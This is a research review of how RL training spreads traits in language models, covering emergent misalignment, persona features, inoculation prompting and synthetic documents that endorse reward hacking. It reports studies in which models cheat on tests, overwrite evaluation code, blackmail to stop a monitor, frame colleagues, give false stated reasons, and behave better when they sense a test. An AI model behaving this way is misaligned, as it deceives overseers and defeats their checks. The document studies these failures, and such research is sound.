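If pre-training text links traits to one another, rewarding good conduct should also have broad effects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which OpenAI published in June 2026. They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of the trained model's RL data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone.

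The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations that other researchers had built independently. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty evaluations showed a statistically significant improvement, and three showed a significant decline.

A narrower version used only health conversations for the 5%. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by an average of 11.3 points. The table gives four of the results, where higher scores mean better conduct.

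| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in the chain of thought | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 (not significant) |

The coding result is the most informative. Because the tasks were impossible, cheating was the only way to pass the tests, so a habit of chasing the visible score would have led to more cheating. If usefulness means passing the tests, the usefulness hypothesis also predicts more cheating and has the same difficulty explaining the result.

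The researchers also trained a model on all the conversations from every domain but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model showed no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the beneficial traits improved seven of them. The gains therefore depended on what was rewarded, not just on exposure to the conversations.

Increased caution explains part of the change, but probably not most of it. The model trained on all domains refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also improved on some tests of ability, including a software-engineering benchmark where its score rose from 23.4%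 to 30.5%, so greater competence may explain some of the better conduct.

A model might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Sixteen of the evaluations used data from real ChatGPT traffic, and the trained model beat the baseline on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points. The benefit in ordinary use may therefore be smaller than the headline figure.

The training also made the model more resistant to prompts that asked for bad behaviour. A prompt asking for bad medical guidance lowered the average score on five health and mental-health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144 for the baseline, but only from 0.455 to 0.336 for the trained model. Both models responded about equally to a prompt asking for careful guidance, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

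This study is better evidence that a trait spreads across subjects than that one trait leads to another, because honest medical advice and honest reports about code may be the same trait in two settings. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that many alignment tests depend on a few underlying tendencies.

### Persona features inside the model

The persona explanation also makes predictions about a model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues looked for personas in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many separate features, few of which are active at once. They built it from the model's activity on pre-training text, which gave 2.1 million features. They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They added each of these to the model's internal activity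 to see which ones changed its answers.

The most effective feature was labelled "toxic persona". In pre-training text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero.

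Several other effective features involved sarcasm. The toxic persona led to more recommendations to break the law but not to more factual errors, whereas one sarcasm feature did increase errors. "Misaligned" therefore covers several groups of traits, and training may strengthen different groups depending on the examples. This could help explain why the cheating models in the UK study framed colleagues but rarely gave malicious answers to open-ended questions.

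Wang and colleagues found these features by examining models that were already misaligned, so their result alone does not show that a persona existed beforehand and caused the change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting persona directions before creating any misaligned model and comparing their effects with those of random directions.

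Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features in text. They strengthened single features in four open models, which produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for text related to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is the most direct support for the idea that pre-training text links the traits, but the matching documents may not have created the features. Testing this would require pre-training a model without such documents.

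### Reward without moral associations

People already regard cheating and bad medical advice as wrong, and pre-training text reflects this. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, asked what reward does when the task has no such associations. They trained models to move through a maze of emotionally neutral emoji, where one kind of tile earned a reward and another brought a penalty. They then extracted two directions from the models' internal activity, one associated with rewarded routes and the other with punished routes. The two directions were nearly opposite, so they formed a single axis from good to bad.

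The researchers then added these directions to the models' activity on unrelated tasks. The punished direction made models describe themselves negatively, express uncertainty, refuse requests and keep retracing their reasoning. The rewarded direction had the opposite effects. The results held when the researchers swapped which tiles earned reward and which earned punishment. They also appeared in models that had never seen the maze, including some that had only been pre-trained. Han and colleagues conclude that training uses an existing representation of how well things are going for the model relative to its goals. They call it "functional welfare" and do not claim that models experience anything.

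A partial replication by Africa, *functional-wellbeing*, found the axis in two Qwen models. The cosine between the rewarded and punished directions, which is −1 when they are exactly opposite, was −0.54 in the smaller model and −0.86 in the larger one. It was +0.09 in a Llama model that failed to master the maze. A model may therefore start to use the axis only as it learns the task, although one failed run is weak evidence for this.

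This finding makes it more plausible that reward has broad side effects, because learning even a meaningless task engages a representation that can affect confidence and refusals. But the effects outside the maze came from adding the directions artificially, so they do not show that maze training alone changed the models' behaviour elsewhere. The effects also largely persisted when SFT replaced RL, so they are not specific to reward.

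The axis also doesn't explain why a model rewarded for cheating would become deceitful. "Good" here means that things are going well, which is also true for a model that cheats successfully. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a similar direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. Pushing the model towards the high end suppressed self-correction. If the two axes are the same, reward might spread confidence between tasks more than it spreads good or bad conduct.

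### Damaged safety training

Emergent misalignment does not require damage to a model's safety training. If it did, a model that never had safety training should be much less affected by training on bad conduct. Wang and colleagues tested this with a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request. Supervised fine-tuning on bad advice made the helpful-only and ordinary versions about equally misaligned. With reinforcement learning, a helpful-only version of o3-mini became more misaligned than the safety-trained one, so safety training may even give some protection.

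Before any further training, the helpful-only GPT-4o already gave harmful responses in a few narrow areas, such as recommending suicide to vulnerable users. Fine-tuning it on examples of cheating, or on harmless answers written by people, raised its misalignment score to as much as three times the original, mostly because it gave more responses of the same kinds. Some misconduct that appears after a model learns to cheat may therefore be an existing fault that training made worse.

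*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explores the idea that harmful training could also damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart. The paper proposes training a model on harmful examples while keeping its portrayals of other characters steady. If the assistant still became malicious, a switch to a different persona would be enough to explain the misconduct. Damage of any kind would not easily explain why rewarding good medical advice improved conduct in coding.

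### Judge error

Most of these studies use language models to judge behaviour, and the judges make mistakes. Golechha and colleagues found that Anthropic's original tests sometimes counted gibberish, confusion or academic discussion from smaller models as misalignment. They replaced the judges with a stricter one that required clear signs of bad intent, such as deliberate harm or power-seeking. Their reported rates come from the stricter judge, so judge error is unlikely to explain all of the misconduct.

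In the Countdown-Code study, the monitor's judgments matched those of human annotators on 75% to 96% of the HumanEval solutions that both assessed, depending on the model, so the exact rates are uncertain. But monitor error alone could explain the rise from 3% to 38% only if the monitor had become far more prone to false alarms as the models changed.

The tests can also miss misconduct. When Golechha and colleagues told a cheating version of Olmo 32B that it was being evaluated, its misalignment fell more than when they told it to behave well. The samples were small, but if models behave better when they recognise a test, the measured rates of misalignment could be too low.

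## Does transfer change when the association behind it is changed?

In most of the evidence so far, researchers saw cheating or bad advice spread, then looked for an existing association in the model or its pre-training text that could explain it. A stronger test keeps the rewarded behaviour the same, changes what the model associates with it, and checks whether the spread changes too. Researchers have tried this by saying in the training prompt that the behaviour is allowed, and by first training the model on documents that present the behaviour differently. Permission often reduces the spread. Documents can create new links between behaviours, but in the most direct test so far they did not remove the existing link between cheating and other misconduct.

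### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the training prompts include an instruction that asks for or permits an unwanted behaviour, and developers remove the instruction when they deploy the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* on programming problems that each came with one visible test. Every solution in the training data cheated by returning the answer to that test instead of solving the problem. In ordinary fine-tuning, the prompt contained only the problem and the test, while the inoculated prompt also said that the code "should only work on the provided test case". The solutions were identical, so the two versions differed only in whether the prompt asked for cheating.

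The researchers then gave the models new problems without the instruction and checked their code against hidden tests. The inoculated models cheated less and solved more problems. Models trained with two of the four instructions did better than the original model, Qwen 2 7B, although every solution they had trained on was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues think the models still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these examples. The method also reduced flattery in maths tutoring, hostility in online debate, and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

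In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model picked up both habits and also showed them in ordinary conversation. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English but often in capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model tended to reply in Spanish without capitals. The prompts did not fully separate the two habits, since the Spanish prompt also weakened the model's use of capitals.

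Tan and colleagues also tested three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, one contained examples of reward hacking, and one contained only unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced broad misalignment for all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the prompt, so the prompt had not simply blocked learning.

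These experiments used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but the method has also worked in reinforcement learning (RL). In Anthropic's study of reward hacking, described earlier, MacDiarmid and colleagues added a system prompt that presented hacking as acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the resulting models still hacked but did not become broadly misaligned, and that the prompt was the most reliable remedy Anthropic tested.

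The usefulness hypothesis does not readily explain this result. Permitting cheating during training changes whether it is what the developers asked for, but does not make sabotage less useful in the situations where researchers later test for it.

### Why permission could limit the spread

Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt makes the behaviour less surprising to the model. If the prompt already accounts for answers in Spanish, the model has to change less to reproduce them, so training puts less pressure on it to answer in Spanish everywhere.

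Log-odds make this more precise. In an example with invented numbers, a model cheats on 1% of ordinary coding requests, and training continues until it cheats on 99% of the training prompts. Without an inoculation prompt, the training prompts are ordinary requests, so the model ends up cheating on 99% of ordinary requests, a rise of 9.2 in log-odds. If an inoculation prompt raises the starting rate on the training prompts to 50%, the log-odds need to rise by only 4.6. If half of that rise carries over to ordinary requests, the model will cheat on about 9% of them.

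The prompt reduces cheating in two ways here. First, it raises the starting rate of cheating, so training has to change the model less. This works only if the prompt's meaning encourages cheating. Second, it makes the training context less like an ordinary request, so only part of the change carries over. A meaningless prompt might also have this second effect.

Wichers and colleagues found evidence that a prompt's meaning matters: prompts that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. But the method also worked on Qwen 2, even though none of their prompts elicited any cheating from it before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to prevent emergent misalignment often elicited neither the narrow bad behaviour nor the broad misalignment, perhaps because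 the model refused harmful requests. Counting how often a model misbehaves may be too crude a measure, because a prompt could make the training answers a thousand times more probable and still leave them too rare to appear in a sample.

In RL, a permissive prompt can speed up cheating at first. If the model cheats with probability *p*, and cheating earns Δ more reward than honesty, a small policy-gradient step on the log-odds of cheating is proportional to

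*p*(1 − *p*)Δ

This is about 25 times larger at *p* = 50% than at *p* = 1%. Permission therefore makes the early updates larger, even though the total change needed is smaller.

Permitting cheating can also affect whether rewarding it leads to other misconduct. In the earlier example of a model that was part conscientious worker and part corner-cutter, rewarding cheating increased lying because only the corner-cutter cheated. Suppose instead that the prompt permits cheating, and both parts then cheat 80% of the time and earn the same reward. Training no longer shifts weight towards the corner-cutter, so the model lies in about 3% of cases instead of 24%.

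### Recontextualisation

In recontextualisation, the model writes its answers under one prompt and is then trained on them under a more permissive one. The table compares this method with the others on a coding task with flawed tests.

| Method | Prompt when the model answers | Prompt for the weight update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | Solve the problem | Solve the problem |
| RL with inoculation | Solve the problem; exploiting the tests is fine | Solve the problem; exploiting the tests is fine |
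| Recontextualisation | Write a general solution; never hard-code the tests | Do anything to pass the tests |

The model first answers under the strict prompt, which makes cheating less common. After a grader scores the answers, the algorithm pairs each one with the permissive prompt and updates the model as if it had answered under that prompt. Rewarding an honest answer then teaches the model to resist an invitation to cheat. If the grader mistakenly rewards a cheating answer, the update teaches the model to cheat when the prompt allows it, not to cheat against instructions.

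*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that recontextualization prevented models from learning four kinds of misbehaviour without any change to the scoring rules. These were writing worse answers to satisfy a crude scoring rule, special-casing code to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the function that evaluates the code, and flattering users.

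Recontextualisation is an imperfect causal test because a strict prompt changes both the answers the model produces and the context in which it learns from them. A cleaner comparison uses a neutral prompt to generate the answers and varies only the prompt used for the update. When the researchers did this on tasks with crude scoring rules, hacking fell only if the update prompt encouraged it. Reversing the two prompts, so that the model is encouraged to hack when it answers but not when it learns, can increase hacking.

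### Does the prompt's meaning matter?

An inoculation prompt might only tie the behaviour to that prompt, so that the model cheats only when the prompt is present, regardless of what the prompt says. Khalifa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Countdown-Code, the number puzzles in which a model can rewrite the program that checks its answer. During RL, they added a passage explaining this loophole. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated nearly 100% of the time with the passage and almost never without it.

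Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the cheating depended on the prompt and that the models had not deeply internalised it. But they did not report a comparison with an irrelevant passage of similar length, so we can't tell whether the explanation of the loophole mattered or whether any extra text would have had the same effect. The method also made Qwen2.5-7B solve fewer puzzles honestly early in training, and the model only partly recovered. Removing the cheats from the earlier fine-tuning data worked better, and the model then solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

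When researchers repeated seven of the supervised set-ups from the two 2025 papers, fixed sentences irrelevant to the behaviour, such as a fact about Venus, partly suppressed unwanted traits in most of them. Real inoculation prompts often suppressed wanted traits too. Rewording the prompt in thousands of ways brought back much of the wanted behaviour but usually also some of the unwanted behaviour. These results suggest that part of the benefit of inoculation comes from tying everything the model learns to a fixed piece of text.

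The meaning of the prompt still matters in several of the original experiments. On insecure code, Tan and colleagues found that a prompt saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors greatly reduced emergent misalignment. A placebo with similar wording but no mention of errors did not, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing C#, worked much less well than instructions to cheat.

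Tan and colleagues also changed a prompt's meaning without changing its words. They first trained a Qwen model to answer in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". (These are not the Alice and Bob of the earlier mixture experiment.) They then used one of these prompts while fine-tuning the model on answers that were both Spanish and capitalised. "You are Bob" now reduced the spread of Spanish about as well as a direct statement about speaking Spanish, although it had not done so before the model learned the association. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

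This is good evidence that a learned association can change how a behaviour spreads. Since Tan and colleagues created the association themselves, the effect does not depend on anything special about pre-training. The result was weaker with Alice, so teaching an association does not guarantee a large effect.

In RL, an apparent effect of meaning can also be an artefact of the algorithm. Early results suggested that recontextualisation could prevent a model from learning to deceive a lie detector, but randomly chosen prompts were later found to work about as well in that experiment. Swapping the prompts had pushed many answers outside GRPO's clipping limits, so those answers contributed nothing to the update. The calculation has since been changed to avoid this.

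Inoculation also does not remove all of the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues could still elicit broad misalignment from inoculated models with a short prompt about writing code, even though the prompt contained no request for malice and had not appeared in training. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts could miss this. The wording of the inoculation prompt can also make a large difference. In the maths-tutoring experiment by Wichers and colleagues, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

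The UK replication of Anthropic's study found no clear benefit from inoculation. The researchers trained Olmo 7B six times, with a different ending to the system prompt each time, and the model learned to hack in every run. Misconduct on the two most sensitive tests, disrupting a monitor and framing a colleague, was highest in the runs with inoculation prompts. This is evidence against a reliable effect, but there was only one run per prompt. The runs also used a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which was associated with less misalignment in this study, so there may have been little misalignment for inoculation to prevent.

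### Documents that present cheating as acceptable

If a prompt that permits cheating works by changing what cheating means to the model, a model that already believes cheating is acceptable might not need the prompt. Jose and Stastny tested this with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated articles and posts to implant a belief or association.

The researchers generated about 56,000 documents, or about 200 million tokens, describing a fictional world in which developers came to value reward hacking as a way to find and fix flaws in their tests. One is a magazine article dated 2035 about how hacking, once a warning sign, became the foundation of trustworthy AI. Before any RL, they trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web documents.

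The RL task consisted of 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so a correct solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by returning the expected answers directly, and the system prompt described both tricks. Jose and Stastny compared these conditions:

- Llama with the standard system prompt.
- Llama with an inoculation prompt, which added that passing the tests was the only goal, or that "reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case".
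- Llama trained first on the documents, with the standard system prompt.

They also trained models on a version of the task without the loopholes. They did five runs per condition without the documents and four with them.

The documents appeared to work. The model described reward hacking more favourably than ordinary Llama did when asked directly, and kept doing so when another model argued against this view over several turns. It also made decisions on related tasks as if the fictional history were true. When shown cheating solutions from RL training, it approved of them more than ordinary Llama did, even when ordinary Llama was given the milder inoculation prompt.

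Jose and Stastny then measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from an automated auditor that looked for conduct such as deceiving users or helping with harmful requests. The other two measured how often the model used blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague for breaking financial rules.

Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 without the documents and between 0.37 and 0.55 with them, so every run with the documents was worse than every run without them (*p* = 0.008). The runs with the documents were also worse on average on each of the ten measures. Models given an inoculation prompt instead of the documents cheated but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

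That comparison overstates the effect of RL, because the documents had already made the model more misaligned. On the monitoring test, the rate of misconduct rose from about 0 to about 0.9 before any RL. Jose and Stastny are not sure why, and note that critics have called the scenario unrealistic. The table leaves that test out.

| | Before RL | After learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
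| Llama without the documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama with the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The increase was about four times as large with the documents. RL on the version without loopholes raised the documents model's score only to 0.334, so most of the increase came from learning to cheat. Cheating also did little harm to ordinary Llama outside the monitoring test, so the inoculation prompt had less harm to prevent.

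The documents made the model learn to cheat sooner, but extra training on cheating probably does not explain the result. Models in both conditions ended up cheating almost 100% of the time. After that, GRPO had almost nothing left to reinforce, and misalignment in the models with documents stayed flat.

This experiment is also partial evidence against the objection that inoculation only ties behaviour to a prompt. The standard and inoculation conditions both used a long, distinctive system prompt about reward hacking, but the instructions at the end differed. An unusual prompt alone therefore cannot explain why only the standard condition increased misconduct.

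### Why the documents may have failed

Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the association between reward hacking and misalignment instead of breaking it. Several paragraphs of the magazine article explain why researchers once saw hacking as a threat. Training a model to predict such text repeatedly exposes it to the two ideas together, even though the article rejects the connection. This resembles similarity as co-occurrence, which depends more on what appears together than on what a text concludes.

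The documents may also have praised a different behaviour from the one the RL rewarded. The article praises systems that find loopholes and tell their developers about them, whereas the RL rewarded passing the tests whether or not the model reported the loophole. A model could learn the article's view and still treat silent cheating as misconduct. However, the model approved of its own cheating solutions when asked. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific tricks might have worked better.

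Another possibility is that there were too few documents. They contained 200 million tokens, less than 0.02% of the several trillion that pre-training can use. The researchers also trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which may have limited the effect. Mixing in more ordinary text did not help. Initial misalignment rose slightly when the generated documents made up only 10% or 1% of the mixture, but those versions also used fewer generated documents, so they do not show what a larger collection would do.

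### Creating a new association

Training on documents can change how behaviour spreads when there is no strong existing association to overcome. Jose and Stastny generated about 19,000 documents (59 million tokens) in which AI systems that exploit loopholes are also consequentialists, meaning they judge actions by their outcomes. One document was a museum label reporting a fictional correlation of 0.89 between the two traits. They trained Llama on these documents and then on the same coding task.

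After learning to cheat, this model gave consequentialist reasons for its answers to ethical questions much more often. Neither the documents nor the RL alone had a comparable effect. Ordinary Llama's ethical reasoning hardly changed when it learned to cheat, so it seems to have lacked a strong association between cheating and consequentialism beforehand.

This is some of the clearest causal evidence for the similarity hypothesis, because only the association differed. The rewarded behaviour and the ethical questions stayed the same, and consequentialist reasoning earned no reward. The association determined whether rewarding cheating changed the model's ethics. The model learned the association from documents added after pre-training, but it learned by predicting text, as it does in pre-training.

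The comparison with the failed inoculation is less conclusive. Jose and Stastny propose that documents can add associations but cannot easily override existing ones, but their two experiments also differed in the number of documents, the trait measured, and whether success meant causing a change or preventing one. A closer comparison would first implant the link between cheating and consequentialism, then try to remove it with a second set of documents.

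*Model Spec Midtraining*, another 2026 study, supports the same conclusion. Li, Wichers and colleagues added documents during midtraining, a stage between pre-training and the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. According to Jose and Stastny, some of the documents linked unrelated traits, such as a preference for certain cheeses and pro-American values. Training the model on one trait then changed the other. Choosing a cheese does not make pro-American values more useful, so the documents probably caused the change. This study also created links and did not try to break any.

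### How long the effects of documents last

Developers want to use midtraining to give models good habits that survive later training. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether descriptions of cheating could change a model's behaviour without examples of it. Some of their documents described Anthropic's model Claude as often cheating, and others described it as never cheating. In a small Claude model, training on the first kind raised reward hacking from 4.1% to 7.2%, while training on the second lowered it to 2.9%.

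Further training resembling Anthropic's normal process largely removed the worst effects, such as deception and overwriting tests, but some smaller effects remained. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues first gave models SFT that left little sign of reward-seeking, then RL in a simple environment that encouraged cheating. Models that had earlier been trained on the documents about cheating showed much more reward-seeking than the others. The documents had therefore changed how the models responded to a later reward.

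OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, found less lasting influence at a larger scale. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AI systems behave well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which AI systems behave badly, and gave a third copy neither set. All three were then trained with SFT and RL on maths, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

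On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the model trained on descriptions of good behaviour chose the best answers and the model trained on descriptions of bad behaviour chose the worst, as expected. The differences were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were less like the documents.

In more realistic conversations, the two kinds of document had similar effects on all but two tests. The model trained on documents about good behaviour was less likely to blackmail, but the model trained on the other kind did better on difficult questions about human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tasks where the models acted as agents, including coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, all three had similar average scores.

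OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment of either kind may have made the topic more prominent to the models, which could help them learn good behaviour during RL. If so, the documents' topic matters more than whether they present it favourably. This could also help explain why Jose and Stastny's documents, which repeatedly linked cheating with the topic of misalignment, made matters worse.

The fading effects fit the similarity hypothesis, since the documents mattered most on questions that resembled them. They also show how hard it is to produce broad changes with such documents. But the OpenAI study tests only whether an implanted tendency lasts. It does not test whether changing an association redirects the effect of a reward, because it did not deliberately reward misconduct and measure its spread. A study could combine the two approaches by giving separate copies of a model increasing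 numbers of documents that approve of cheating, then applying the same RL to each. If misalignment kept rising with the number of documents, the failure could not be explained by too little text.

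## Why do models learn habits that do nothing to earn the reward?

Models can learn useless habits because a reward for the final answer strengthens everything in the sample, whether or not it helped produce that answer. A habit can spread if it happens to appear more often in high-scoring samples than in low-scoring ones. If the habit doesn't lower the reward, later training may do little to remove it.

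### Credit for the whole sample

When a grader scores only the outcome, GRPO gives each sample a single advantage and applies it to every token. With *A_g* for the advantage of sample *g*, the update is proportional to

Σ_g *A_g* Σ_t ∇log π(token *t* of sample *g*)

No term in this sum depends on what a particular token contributed. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this and notes that when one correct step in the middle of a solution makes it succeed, the update also reinforces "irrelevant preamble and filler". *TACO* (2026) applies the argument to tools. A tool call gains probability whenever the sample ends in a right answer, even if the call contributed nothing, and a sound opening step loses probability if a later call makes the answer wrong.

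Filler also appears in samples that fail, so it does not always become more common. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times and gets it right four times. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If "let me double-check" appears in three right answers and one wrong answer, the net push on the phrase is 3 − 1 = +2, even if the checking changed nothing. If it appears in two right answers and two wrong ones, the net push is zero.

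When a phrase is unrelated to success, one group may make it more common and the next may make it less common. These effects average out over many groups, although chance can still make the phrase more or less common overall, as it does with neutral genes in a small population.

The upward and downward pushes on a phrase's probability do not average out if something earlier in the sample leads to both the phrase and the right answer. For example, a model might start some solutions carefully and others hastily, and the careful ones might more often reach the right answer and include a phrase about double-checking. Rewarding right answers then makes careful starts more common, and the phrase becomes more common with them. This is the covariance from the mixture model, applied within a single context. Removing only the phrase would not change how often the model is right, so the phrase's task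 usefulness is zero.

### The loan officer

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a LessWrong post, uses "vestigial reasoning" to mean patterns in a chain of thought that once correlated with reward but serve no purpose for the model. Its main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to assess applications for a $5,000 loan. The prompt asked the model to judge whether each applicant would repay, write out its reasoning and then recommend approval or rejection. But training rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American.

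The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, each applicant's expenses exceeded their income by $1,090. The model called this shortfall a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of high risk for the American.

The post explains this step by step:

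1. Early in training, some samples approve a Canadian by luck, after reasoning about something else, such as the applicant's job.
2. The reward strengthens both the approval and the reasoning about jobs.
3. The model gradually learns to go straight from nationality to a decision, which takes no written reasoning.
4. Samples that discuss jobs now earn as much as samples that discuss nationality, so the reward does not favour stating the real reason.
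5. Once nearly every answer is right, the updates become very small and the existing mix of reasoning remains.

Results with other hidden rules fit this account. The changes were modest, but the model tended to cite an attribute more after training if citing it had correlated with correct answers beforehand, and less if it had correlated with wrong ones. For example, when the rule was to approve people whose expenses exceeded their income, ordinary reasoning about income led to the wrong decision, so reward favoured samples that played income down or discussed something else.

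Arditi tested whether the model needed its reasoning by forcing it to answer immediately. It followed the nationality rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. The post concludes that the reasoning is mostly vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That conclusion seems too strong, because the model lost roughly a third to a half of its advantage over guessing, which would score about 50%.

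Another test in the original study suggests that the reasoning did affect the recommendations. The researchers took 1,200 samples whose reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the applicant's nationality, kept the reasoning and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model usually followed the reasoning when it conflicted with the application.

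Both results make sense if nationality affects the reasoning, the reasoning affects the recommendation, and nationality also has a weaker direct effect on the recommendation. The stated reasons would then be false, but the reasoning text would still influence the decision. "Partly redundant" describes such reasoning better than "vestigial". The model also earned a small reward for putting its reasoning and recommendation in the right format, so including a reasoning section had some use, even though its content could vary freely.

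A commenter on the post describes a clearer case, though without figures. A model filing expense claims earned more reward for larger claims but lost reward for writing that it planned to lie. It learned to inflate claims after innocent-looking reasoning, and kept inflating them when the commenter deleted that reasoning.

### What a length cost changes

Once a model has mastered a task, training puts little pressure on it to drop a harmless habit, because a group of samples that all succeed or all fail produces no update (*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, 2026).

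Suppose all eight answers to a problem are right, and four of them include an idle check of 200 tokens. Every sample gets a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the check stays as common as before. If the developers subtract 0.001 from the reward for each token, and the samples are otherwise equally long, those with the check get 0.2 less than the others. GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns this gap into advantages of −1 for samples with the check and +1 for those without, the same as for wrong and right answers in the earlier example. Even a very small length penalty can therefore have a large effect when the samples' rewards are otherwise equal.

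Another commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* expects idle reasoning to be mostly absent when training includes a length penalty, the reward depends only on outcomes, and the test tasks resemble the training tasks. The post's author agrees that a length penalty would probably remove it, and suspects that the loan model would write no reasoning at all, but advises against the penalty because it could also reward a model for compressing its reasoning into a form that people cannot read.

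### Backtracking that leaves accuracy unchanged

Reasoning models often backtrack, writing "Wait, ..." or "Actually, ..." and then trying something else. *Backtracking is Decorative*, presented at ICML 2026, tested whether this habit explains their accuracy. The researchers removed the internal signal that drives this habit, which cut backtracking roughly in half. Accuracy did not change, and this held across several model families and for both mathematical and other reasoning.

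They also traced the whole mechanism in one model. Three of its four parts already existed in the base model, including one that tracks whether the solution is going well and one that produces the interrupting word. RL added the fourth, a gate that combines the earlier signals. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) had similarly traced backtracking to a direction in the base model's internal activity. However, strengthening that direction did not make the base model backtrack. It therefore seems that pre-training supplies most of the habit's parts and later training connects them.

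Removing half the interruptions does not show that the rest are useless, since the rest may be the ones that correct mistakes. Other studies suggest that many interruptions change little. According to *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), about 87% of samples from three 32-billion-parameter models contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times per sample on average. In *ReasonOps* (2026), a model judged 1,294 backtracking events on a test of difficult science questions, classing 85.4% as re-checks of a single calculation, fact or claim and only 1.6% as changes of strategy. Re-checking can still be worthwhile if it occasionally catches an error.

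Timing may help distinguish useful interruptions from idle ones. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates a "wait" that comes before the probability of the answer jumps, which usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning, from one after the jump, which usually verifies or restates it. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), based on 6,000 Qwen3-8B solutions to competition problems, likewise treats a little self-correction as healthy and repeated bursts late in a solution as more worrying.

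The best evidence that backtracking can help comes from models that reason through repeated internal steps instead of written text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that these models switched from one settled answer to another on 32% of questions, and accuracy was 34% higher on those questions than on the rest. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The models seem to be correcting errors, but comparing different questions does not prove that switching caused the higher accuracy.

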